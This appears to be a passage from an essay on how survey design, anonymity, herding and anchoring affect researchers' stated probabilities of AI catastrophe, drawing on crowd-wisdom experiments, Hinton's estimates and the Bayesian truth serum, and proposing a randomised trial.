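For AI catastrophe, the direction of the bias is unknown and may differ between groups. A hypothetical survey covers 500 researchers in sceptical university departments and 500 at organisations that work on AI risk. In the departments, 20% put the chance of catastrophe above 10%, but half of them deny it when asked directly. At the organisations, 60% put it above 10%, and half of the other 40% falsely say they do. Direct questions would suggest that 10% of the first group and 80% of the second hold this view, or 45% overall, when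 the true figure is 40%. A perfectly accurate indirect method would give a lower figure than direct questions, and anyone who assumed that higher estimates are more accurate would wrongly reject it.

Splitting the results by group would reveal the problem in principle. But in a list experiment with 500 people in each group, each estimate has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so the experiment could easily miss the ten-point understatement in the departments.

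Indirect methods also can't improve figures that respondents make up on the spot or correct self-deception, because the respondent isn't hiding a different answer in either case.

Careless answers can look like shading in opposite directions in different groups. Suppose nobody shades an answer, and 5% of researchers in the departments and 80% at the organisations put the chance above 10%. Direct questions would get both figures right. If a fifth of respondents clicked at random, the crosswise model would give 14% for the departments and 74% for the organisations. Anyone comparing the two methods would wrongly conclude that, when asked directly, researchers understate their worry in the departments and overstate it at the organisations.

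## Herding when estimates are shared

A researcher may give a different probability of AI catastrophe if she knows it will be published, and the published number may influence other people's estimates. Anonymity removes only the first effect. A researcher filling in an untraceable web form may still remember that Hinton said 10% to 20% and rely on his figure. Deutsch and Gerard's students did something similar when they sat behind partitions and followed what they believed were other people's answers.

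The reputational models explain why someone might copy a number to look competent. But someone who only wants to be right also has reason to move towards others' estimates, because those people may know something she doesn't. This causes problems when somebody later averages the answers or counts how many experts agree.

### What lost independence costs

Suppose n people each give an estimate, the error in each has variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ. (Nobody can observe the true probability of AI catastrophe, so "error" here means the distance from the best estimate anyone could make on today's evidence.) The variance of their average is

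σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/n, so a large group gives a very precise average. With 100 people and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 0.307σ², which is what about 3.3 independent people would achieve. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent estimates can never exceed 1/ρ:

| People asked | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
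|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10.8 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

Researchers who read the same papers will share some errors even if they never hear each other's estimates. Hearing those estimates makes their errors more correlated.

An error that everyone shares can't be detected from the answers alone, because it moves them all together and leaves their spread unchanged. The 59 published answers from the February 2026 summit had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. The usual formula, which assumes independent errors, gives their average a standard error of about 3 points. The actual correlation between the errors is unknown, but if it were 0.3, the standard error would be about 16 points.

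### Two experiments that seem to disagree

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested whether seeing other people's estimates makes a group less accurate. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. Each student sat alone in a cubicle and answered each question five times. Between rounds, students saw the group's average for some questions, everyone's answers for others, and nothing for the rest. They earned money only for answers close to the truth, so they had little reason to conform for its own sake.

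When students saw other people's answers, their own answers converged and they became more confident, but the group as a whole did not become significantly more accurate. The true figure also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range.

For example, three people might guess 10, 20 and 60 when the truth is 40. After seeing each other's guesses, they say 25, 30 and 35. Their average is 30 both times, so it is no closer to the truth. But an observer who saw the first guesses would have thought 40 quite possible, while one who saw only the second would probably think the answer lies between 25 and 35.

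All three people in this example moved closer to the truth. For any set of guesses,

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the guesses.

In this example, the group's error is 567 − 467 = 100 before the exchange and 117 − 17 = 100 after it. If the spread falls and the group's error stays the same, the individuals must have improved on average, and a later reanalysis of the Zurich data found that they had. Sharing estimates can therefore make individuals more accurate while leaving the group's estimate no better, or even worse.

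Lorenz and colleagues also noticed that students' first answers varied less when they knew the group would see them, mainly on the questions about crime. The students may have felt uneasy about submitting an outlandish number, even anonymously. If so, expecting an audience had some effect on their answers, although the experiment was designed to study only the effect of seeing other people's estimates.

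Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola replied in 2017 with a larger experiment, which Becker's *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (2018) describes in detail. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar or the calories in a plate of food. Most worked in groups of 40. After a first guess, they saw the average guess of the people they were connected to and could revise their own guess twice.

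In groups where everyone had the same number of connections, the spread of answers fell by 43%, much as in Zurich, but the error of the group's average also fell, by 10%, and that of its median by 12%. Control groups that revised their guesses without seeing anyone else's did not improve significantly. The connected groups improved because people with better first guesses tended to change them less, and so pulled the others towards the truth. Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect a gain of this size.

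Other groups, in which one randomly chosen person had far more connections than anyone else, did not reliably improve. The error of the group's average fell by 43% when that person's first guess pulled the others towards the truth, and rose by 19% when it pulled them away.

Public discussion of AI catastrophe looks more like Becker's groups with someone at the centre. Millions of people have heard Hinton's estimate, while nobody hears a typical ESPAI respondent's. The central figures may know more than the average researcher, since fame isn't random, but nobody can check whether they do on this question. The mechanism that helped Becker's other groups also seems less dependable here, because it requires the people who hold firm to be the ones who are right. On AI catastrophe, those who hold firm may instead be the people who have defended a number in public for years.

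*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants to try to reconcile the conflicting results. The best arrangement depended on how the first guesses were distributed. Equal influence works better when they fall fairly evenly around the middle. A dominant group member can help when a few guesses are wildly high, because those guesses distort a plain average and a randomly chosen member is unlikely to have made one of them.

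In the model of Almaatouq and colleagues, whether a dominant voice improves a group's estimate depends on how skewed the answers are and on whether the group tends to guess too high or too low. ESPAI's answers are skewed in a way that could favour a dominant voice, with a mean far above the median. But people disagree about whether estimates of AI catastrophe tend to be too high or too low.

### Hiding the earlier forecasts

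Estimize is a website where finance professionals, students and others predict companies' earnings. Until late 2015, users could look at the current average and other people's forecasts before entering their own. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) used the site's records to identify who had looked. Those users put less weight on their own information. Their individual forecasts were more accurate, but the average forecast for a company became less accurate as more of its forecasters looked.

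People who choose to look at earlier forecasts may differ from those who don't, so Da and Huang ran an experiment with the site in 2015. For randomly selected companies, they hid the earlier forecasts from randomly selected users and asked for a blind forecast. They then showed those users the earlier forecasts and let them revise their own. In the pilot, which covered 13 companies, the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten companies, less accurate for two, and equally accurate for one. If neither method were better, a result at least this favourable to blind forecasts would occur about 2% of the time. Estimize began hiding the average from everyone that November, and its averages became more accurate over the following year.

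When forecasters see each other's estimates, their individual forecasts can improve while the group's average becomes less accurate. Suppose 100 people hold equally good independent evidence, and one of them publishes her estimate first. Each of the other 99 then weights her estimate and their own evidence equally. This is sensible because it halves the variance of each follower's error. But her estimate now has just over half the weight in the group's average, which is only as accurate as the average of about four independent estimates.

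The first person to publish an estimate may not be the best informed. Da and Huang found that the most influential Estimize users were no more accurate than others, and that their early mistakes tended to remain in the final average.

Becker's participants all made a first guess before seeing anyone else's, whereas Estimize users submitted their forecasts one after another. That probably explains some of the difference between the results. People have also published AI catastrophe probabilities one after another, over many years. A mistaken early estimate of AI catastrophe could influence people for decades, whereas an early mistake on Estimize stopped mattering once the company announced its earnings.

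### Hinton's two numbers

In March 2023, a CBS interviewer asked Hinton how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. He joked that the chance was between 0% and 100%, and would say only that it was "not inconceivable", as the forum post *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* records. Later that year, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* ("Hinton hits back at Jensen Huang", 2026), he put the chance of catastrophic consequences at about 10%.

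In a 2024 interview, he said he thought the risk was more than 50%, but added, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less." Taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew, he thought 10% to 20% was plausible.

The two numbers have since circulated separately. Axios gave only the lower one in September 2026, while If Anyone Builds It quotes only the higher one. Someone who reads just the lower figure has no way of knowing that it already includes other people's opinions. (The 50-50 chance in the headline of BNN Bloomberg's *50-50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024) is for a different event, since AI could outsmart humanity without destroying it.)

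Hinton's deference is reasonable. If well-informed colleagues have seen the same evidence and reached much lower numbers, he has some reason to doubt his own. A figure that draws on everyone's judgment is probably a better basis for deciding what to do, or what to tell the public, than one that draws only on his. The Estimize users who looked at other forecasts were individually more accurate for the same reason.

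Averaging estimates causes a problem when a researcher has already adjusted hers toward her colleagues'. If nine researchers believe the probability is 10% and a tenth believes it is 50%, the average of their beliefs is 14%. But if the tenth defers to the group and reports 14%, while the others report what they believe, the average of the reports is only 10.4%. Her evidence raises the average by 0.4 percentage points instead of the four it should have, because the other nine opinions are counted twice, once in their own answers and again in hers.

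If all ten defer equally, they all report 14%. The average is unchanged, but the identical answers make the group appear to agree much more than it does. So deference shifts the average only when one side defers more than the other. Hinton is an example of someone deferring from the high side, but a researcher who privately believes 0.1% might equally say 2% because Hinton and Bengio are worried. Nobody has measured which direction is more common, so we can't tell whether deference makes published averages too low or too high.

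Hinton's lower figure has stayed stable even though the event and the deadline attached to it have changed. TechSpot quotes him agreeing with Musk on a 10% to 20% chance that AI systems "will take over". In The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, the same range is for human extinction within three decades. In October 2026, it was for extinction within the next few decades. Meanwhile, according to 箫雨's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) ("Hinton, the 'godfather of AI'"), his estimate of how soon a catastrophe might happen had dropped from 30 to 50 years, to 10 to 20, and then to ten or less. If he had worked out the probability afresh each time, it would probably have changed more.

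Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that Hinton's 10% figure wasn't based on science or research. Hinton replied, in a Guardian interview described by 凤凰网, that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen. He said nobody would get into a car if told it had a 10% chance of overturning. A researcher who moves her own estimate towards 10% because of Hinton's figure may therefore be treating a warning as a forecast.

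### Whether published numbers attract later ones

People who work on AI have many chances to hear each other's estimates. If Anyone Builds It criticizes many people in Silicon Valley for trading p(doom) figures "a bit like baseball cards". Journalists also repeat the best-known figures when they ask for new ones. The Conversation introduced five experts' answers with Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%, but three of the five said that AI does not pose an existential risk, so his number can't have influenced them much.

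Sometimes the question includes a number. The BBC presenter had already mentioned 10% when Hinton called it not unreasonable, and we don't know what he would have said if she had said 2% or 40%. Psychologists call this pull towards a starting number "anchoring".

Hinton also said that an estimate of 1% would be silly, though he acknowledged that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, who put the chance of doom at 70% in 2023, thought people with estimates below about 20% were "being very unreasonable". A researcher who hears such remarks learns what well-known people believe and what they would think of her for disagreeing. If she then raises her estimate on an anonymous form, she was probably persuaded by their opinion, but if she raises it only in public, she probably feared their disapproval.

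Round numbers make anchoring hard to detect. Hubinger, Nanda and Buterin have all used 10% in their public estimates. They may have influenced one another, but 10% is also a natural figure to round to, so they could easily have chosen it independently.

The surveys offer some evidence that famous people's estimates don't strongly influence respondents. ESPAI's median for an extremely bad outcome was still 5% in 2023, although Hinton and others had begun to state higher figures publicly by then. But the earlier survey's 5% had become well known, and some respondents may have anchored on it. In the persuasion tournament, four months of exposure to other people's forecasts and arguments hardly brought the two sides' forecasts closer, which suggests that people with settled views resist such influence. It is weaker evidence about the many researchers who have never thought about the question.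 No one seems to have published an experiment in which a random half of researchers see earlier AI catastrophe probabilities and the rest do not.

If people do anchor on survey results, it matters which summary they see. In Zurich, the average that Lorenz and colleagues showed to students was often far too high, because a few students made enormous guesses. For example, Switzerland had registered 198 murders, but the students' median first guess was 170 and their mean was 838. Seeing the mean drew people upwards, which helped slightly because most had guessed too low. Likewise, a researcher whose own estimate is 10% would be drawn downwards if she read that ESPAI's median was 5%, and upwards if she read that its mean was 16.2%.

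### An audience at Harvard

The most direct measurement of influence on these probabilities comes from the Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares also wrote *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares helped assess the effect of his own talk.

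About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same anonymous poll before and after. Their median answer rose from the 40% to 60% range to the 60% to 80% range. The wide ranges exaggerate the change, since the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54 of the 89) didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and six lowered it. The change depended on how much people already knew about the arguments:

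| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised their answer | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The fall in the experts' estimates comes from just two people and could easily be chance. The larger pattern is more convincing. Before the event, people who knew more about the subject gave much the same answers as people who knew less, but afterwards the newcomers' answers were higher. This fits the idea that people without a settled estimate are the most easily swayed.

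The study has weaknesses besides its self-selected audience. Another 40 people answered only the first poll, and if some of them skipped the second because the talk didn't impress them, the reported average change is too large. The study also had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing the talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt some pressure to give higher answers afterwards, which anonymous polling reduces but can't eliminate.

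The study also measures more than herding, because the audience heard an hour of arguments and may have changed their minds for good reasons without copying anyone's number. People who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign of real belief change. They are probably right, but greater confidence isn't a sign of greater accuracy, since the students in Zurich also became more confident while their groups' answers got no better.

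Everyone in the room heard the same arguments from Soares. If those arguments were misleading, they will have misled many people in the same direction, and polling 1,000 listeners instead of 89 would not have averaged out the error.

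## Designing an elicitation that puts less pressure on the answer

Survey organisers can decide who will see an answer, what the respondent sees before giving it, and what hints the questionnaire contains. Each of these choices has a drawback, and no survey design can remove an error that all the respondents share.

### Whose reaction the respondent fears

Organisers should find out which audience people fear before they choose a method, because hiding a name from newspaper readers does little for someone who is worried about her colleagues. They could interview a few members of the group and ask who they would least like to see their answer. AI Impacts already has test respondents say aloud what they think the questions mean as they take its survey. The same sessions could reveal what people think the organisers hope to hear. This takes a few days and, in a small group, uses up some of the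 respondents.

A conference author answering a web survey may not worry about any particular person's reaction. A safety specialist is more likely to worry about peers and funders. A company executive has to consider reporters, investors, regulators and her own board, who may not all want the same number.

### Who needs the names, and who keeps them

Organisers can send reminders and payments knowing only who has taken part. For a 2012 paper on research misconduct, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec surveyed psychologists using an email procedure that tracked who had taken part but kept their answers anonymous.

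Organisers need to link names to answers if they want to follow people over several years, compare private answers with public ones, query an impossible answer or delete the answer of someone who changes her mind. Full anonymity prevents all of this. It may also make respondents less careful, as it did in the student experiments.

If a link between respondents and their answers is necessary, an outside body such as a university survey centre can hold it and delete it on a stated date. Outside custody helps when the organiser is a friend of the respondents or may one day review their papers, but it costs money and requires respondents to trust one more institution. Only deletion protects them against a later leak or a court order.

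### What to publish

Setting minimum group sizes and removing revealing comments reduce the risk of re-identification, but neither helps if everyone agrees. If organisers report that all ten executives in a survey put the risk above 10%, readers know this about each executive without having to match names to answers. If each executive independently had an 80% chance of giving an answer above 10%, all ten would do so about 11% of the time.

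Organisers can protect a group of ten well-known people by deciding beforehand to report only whether at least half of them gave a probability above 10%, although readers then learn very little. With 60 specialists, organisers can safely publish a median and quartiles for the whole group, but probably not a breakdown by employer. With 3,000 authors, they can publish the full distribution and compare large subgroups.

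### What respondents see first

Respondents should write down a number before they see anyone else's. This keeps their errors more independent, and in the line-judging experiments, writing down an answer first reduced conformity more than anonymity did. The organisers can then show a summary and invite revisions, as a Delphi panel does, and report both sets of answers. A second round takes more time, and some people won't return for it.

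The sponsor's name can also suggest to respondents which answer is expected. In 2022 AI Impacts tried invitations with the logos of Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and AI Impacts, and with no logos. The combinations of logos it tried all drew response rates of 8% to 9% before reminders. Response rates varied more with the stated affiliations, but in no sensible pattern. Oxford did especially well alone and especially badly alongside the Future of Humanity Institute, which was then part of it. This is weak evidence, because AI Impacts was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time. A large survey could easily vary the sponsor alone.

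If the invitation is vague, people can't use their views about extinction to decide whether to take part. But some may feel misled when they see the question, and executives' lawyers will probably insist on seeing the question first. Payment is a less awkward way to reach people with no interest in the subject. AI Impacts suggests offering some invitees much more than its usual $50, which would show whether people who respond only to a larger payment hold different views.

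Asking people who decline to respond for their reasons takes little effort but may yield little. In 2024, AI Impacts gave them a link for explaining why, and 12 out of tens of thousands used it. Two of the 12 said, among other things, that they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

The answer scale is harder to get right. In the survey where a change of format moved estimates of extinction by a factor of 750,000, the people who gave the tiny estimates had first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X". A commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that percentages also anchor people, drawing them towards numbers from 1 to 99, and wondered whether experts would be affected as much as the public. AI Impacts doubts that this explains ESPAI's 5%,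 because someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would presumably choose 0 or 1.

The best default is probably to give respondents a blank box that accepts decimals, but ask a random fraction of them for odds instead, without showing them examples. Ranges like those in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* let people reveal less, but they hide any shift within a range.

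### Three groups compared

These choices lead to quite different designs for large and small groups:

| | 3,000 conference authors | 60 safety specialists | 10 company executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience most likely to matter | The organisers, perhaps an employer | Colleagues and funders | Investors, reporters, regulators, the board |
| Link to names | None, with a separate list for payments | Held outside, deleted after the last round | None |
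| Others' numbers | Not shown | Shown after a private first answer | Not shown |
| Published | Full distribution and large subgroups | Median and quartiles | One statement, fixed in advance |
| Main remaining weakness | Careless answers and non-response | Recognition by peers | Almost no detail |

Indirect methods such as randomised response are an option only for the authors, because these methods are far too imprecise for the other two groups. A survey may be the wrong tool for the executives. They could give franker answers in a private conversation with someone they already trust, though outsiders would have to rely on that person's account of them.

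### Paying for honesty

These measures all reduce the reasons to distort an answer, but none of them rewards an honest one. A Brier score can't do so either if nobody will ever collect the reward. In 2004, Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which scores each person's answers against other people's answers instead of against the outcome.

Each respondent gives her own answer and predicts what share of the others will choose each option. Her answer then earns an information score:

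information score = ln(share who chose the answer ÷ geometric mean of the predicted shares).

Suppose 30% of researchers choose "above 10%" and the geometric mean of their predictions of that share is 15%. The answer is twice as common as predicted, so everyone who chose it scores ln 2, or about 0.69. If every respondent predicted exactly 15%, those who chose "10% or less" score ln(0.70/0.85), or about −0.19. Respondents also earn points for accurate predictions.

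This rewards honesty because a person's own opinion is some evidence about other people's. Suppose all researchers initially think the share of worried colleagues is equally likely to be 20% or 40%. A worried researcher counts her own opinion as evidence for the higher figure and predicts 33%, while a sceptic predicts 29%. The worried researcher therefore expects worry to be more common than the average prediction. If everyone else is honest, her expected score is 0.05 for telling the truth and −0.06 for hiding her worry. The sceptic's expected score is 0.01 for telling the truth and −0.10 for feigning worry.

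The argument holds only if the group is large, the set of answers is fixed, respondents start with the same beliefs about their colleagues, and the others answer honestly. But a Brier score that someone actually pays out rewards honesty whatever other people do. Lehmann (2024) reviews more than 25 schemes of this general kind in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* and points out that people's starting beliefs often differ greatly in practice. That is likely here too, since a worried researcher at MIRI and one in a sceptical university department will have very different ideas of how common their own views are.

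Respondents might also do just as well by coordinating on a false answer. In an experiment with peer prediction, a simpler method related to the truth serum, online participants soon learned to coordinate on untrue reports that paid more. Participants who received a fixed fee were more truthful. Theorists later devised versions of the serum that work with as few as three people, but ten executives who know each other could easily coordinate.

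Another scheme, reciprocal scoring, pays forecasters for predicting what a second group will say. Lehmann describes a 2021 experiment with 1,284 people by Ezra Karger and colleagues. Those paid for matching superforecasters' estimates were about as accurate as those paid for matching the real outcomes, and more accurate than those paid for neither. But a researcher forecasting AI catastrophe would lose money by using evidence she didn't expect the other group to have.

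### Whether the truth serum works

Few people could follow the formula, so organisers usually tell respondents that honest answers will earn them the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", because it works only if people believe the claim, and would work equally well without a formula. We therefore learn little about the serum itself from studies that use this method.

Telling people that a survey rewards honesty seems to have some effect. In one experiment, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when the question was hypothetical, but gave 44% when the money was real. Those told that the survey rewarded honesty said 47%. In another experiment, 40% of students voted for a real donation and 81% for a hypothetical one. The promised reward for honesty lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66%, and it affected only women and people who were new to such experiments,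 groups that exclude many AI researchers.

In a more recent test, *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen asked 706 people in Britain how far they agreed with seven statements on subjects such as torture and free will. The serum made no significant difference to the answers to any of the statements, although an earlier study had found that it changed the answers to four of them. Schoenegger and Verheyen caution that they could have missed small effects.

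John, Loewenstein and Prelec's survey is the closest precedent for asking researchers something awkward. They wrote to 5,964 psychologists at major American universities, and 2,155 responded. The survey asked whether they had ever engaged in ten questionable research practices. A random group learned that a scoring system would judge how truthful they were, and that their scores would determine how much the organisers gave to a charity of their choice. This avoided having to know whom to pay. For four of the practices, the percentages who admitted to them were:

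| Practice | Ordinary survey | Truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying data | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6 | 22.5 |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0 | 35.0 |
| Not reporting everything a study measured | 63.4 | 66.5 |

Only the second and third differences were clearly larger than chance would explain across ten comparisons. Admissions tended to rise more for practices that respondents found harder to defend, as we would expect if the serum helped people overcome embarrassment. But the psychologists in the serum group were both asked to be honest and rewarded for it, so we can't tell from the study which of these mattered. Interpreting the results also requires assuming that more admissions meant more honesty, and it wouldn't be safe to assume that higher probabilities of AI catastrophe are more honest.

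The psychologists also estimated how many of their colleagues had engaged in each practice, and how many of those would admit it. Dividing the admission rate by the estimated share who would admit it gives another estimate of how common the practice is. AI executives could answer similar questions about one another. If 20% of them say "above 10%" and they believe that only half of the colleagues who hold that view would admit it, the implied share who hold it is 40%. The result would be only as accurate as their knowledge of one another, but it would quantify Coxon's claim about what executives say in private.

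For a survey like ESPAI, the prediction question is probably more useful than the reward. If researchers predict that 15% of their colleagues will say "above 10%" and 30% do, many of them are wrong about which answer would meet with approval. The organisers should ask for predictions after the main question, because Schoenegger and Verheyen found weak evidence that making predictions changes people's own answers. They should also be wary of promising that honest answers earn the most, since that is true only if the Bayesian truth serum's assumptions hold.

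### One's own view, and the view after deferring

Hinton volunteered two numbers, though people who quote him usually cite only one. A survey could ask everyone for both an independent impression and an all-things-considered belief. Aird (2021), in *Independent impressions*, describes an independent impression as what someone would believe if she considered other people's reasons but ignored the fact that they disagree with her. Her all-things-considered belief also takes into account who disagrees and how far she trusts their judgment. Aird bases decisions on the all-things-considered belief but tries to keep reporting the independent impression, because communities may otherwise become too certain and too uniform. Gregory Lewis, in a post quoted in *Independent impression*, called the two "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered".

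*Six Roles for Inclination*, a philosophy paper, gives a related reason for asking. Someone who defers to experts may still feel that her original view is right, and knowing about such inclinations can help a group reach the truth. Organisers who average the first numbers avoid counting the same opinions twice. In the comments on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one participant proposed asking for both numbers and predicted that the second would vary less.

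Asking for two numbers may also reduce the pressure. A researcher whose own estimate is 60% can give it alongside an all-things-considered estimate of 20%, which shows that she knows how unusual her view is. The organisers then have to resist publishing only the more respectable figure.

If researchers also ask a respondent what she thinks her colleagues believe, they can estimate how much she defers to them. Suppose her own view is 40%, she thinks her colleagues average 10%, and her final answer is 20%. She has moved 20 of the 30 points towards them, so she gives their opinion two-thirds of the weight. If named respondents appeared to defer much more than anonymous ones, some of that deference would probably come from a wish for approval.

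Not everyone can keep the two numbers apart. A commenter on Aird's post thought it hard to do so for long, because other people's opinions gradually affect how one sees the evidence. A sceptic commenting on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* raised the more basic objection that the probabilities machine-learning researchers write on surveys mean very little and don't represent their own views. Asking someone whose first number was a guess for a second would just produce another guess. The two-number question therefore suits the 60 specialists better than the 3,000 authors, though the organisers could try it on a random sample of the authors.

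### The missing experiment

Nobody has yet randomly assigned AI researchers to answer with or without their names, although such a trial would not be complicated. The organisers would invite researchers to a study that randomly assigns them to answer anonymously, confidentially or with their name published. Those who consent would then learn their condition, see the same question with the same blank box, and be free to withdraw. Comparing the anonymous and confidential groups would show the effect of the organisers knowing who gave each answer, and comparing the confidential and named groups would show the effect of publication.

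Everyone in the anonymous group should use one shared link, so that the organisers can count the forms but not trace them. Participants in this group can't withdraw an answer after submitting it, because the organisers can't tell which one is theirs. To compare all three groups fairly, the organisers should therefore count only withdrawals made before submission, and report later ones separately. They should also hold back the named answers until everyone has finished, because early answers could anchor later ones.

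To compare two groups with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, each needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

people. Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers and δ is the difference to detect, both measured in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so that a move from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for about as much as one from 5% to 10%. Suppose σ is 2, which would put about two-thirds of answers between 0.7% and 28% if they centred on 5%. A shift from 5% to 8% is a difference of 0.50, so each group needs about 250 people, or 750 in all. A stricter test that allows for three comparisons would need about 330 per group. At $50 each, 750 participants would cost $37,500.

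With 60 specialists, or 20 per group, the trial could reliably detect only a shift from 5% to about 24%. With 3,000 authors, it could detect a shift from 5% to 6.3%. An answer of 0% has no log-odds, so the organisers would have to decide in advance how to treat it, for example by counting it as 0.01%, and check whether that choice affects the result.

Withdrawals could bring back the selection effect that randomisation removes. Suppose nobody misstates their estimate, but the most worried fifth of the attributed group withdraw when they learn their names will appear. If the answers follow a bell curve in log-odds, the group's average falls from 5% to about 2.5%. In log-odds, that is a bigger shift than the one from 5% to 8%.

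The organisers can bound the error from withdrawals by working out the most extreme results they allow. Suppose all 250 people in the anonymous group answer, and 100 of them (40%) say "above 10%". In the attributed group, 50 of 250 withdraw, and 60 of the remaining 200 (30%) say "above 10%". If none of the 50 would have given that answer under their own names, the share in the full group would be 24%. If all of them would have, it would be 44%. The effect of publication could therefore range from a fall of 16 percentage points to a rise of four. The width of this range, 20 points, equals the withdrawal rate, so even a moderate number of withdrawals could leave the direction of the effect unknown. An average in log-odds can't be bounded this way, because someone who withdrew might have answered 0.0000001% or even less.

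Offering an anonymous form to people who withdraw would narrow the range. Suppose all 50 fill it in and 30 say "above 10%". Because people were assigned to the groups at random, about 100 of the 250 in the attributed group should hold that view. That leaves 70 of the 200 who stayed, or 35%, but only 30% said so under their own names. Half of the ten-point gap would then come from withdrawals and half from shading. Some people would refuse this form too, but the remaining range would depend only on them.

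Researchers who refuse to be named won't consent to the full trial, and they may be the ones who would change their answers most in public. The organisers could offer them a smaller trial with only the anonymous and confidential conditions. Comparing their anonymous answers with those of people who accepted the full trial would show whether researchers who avoid publicity are more or less worried about AI catastrophe.
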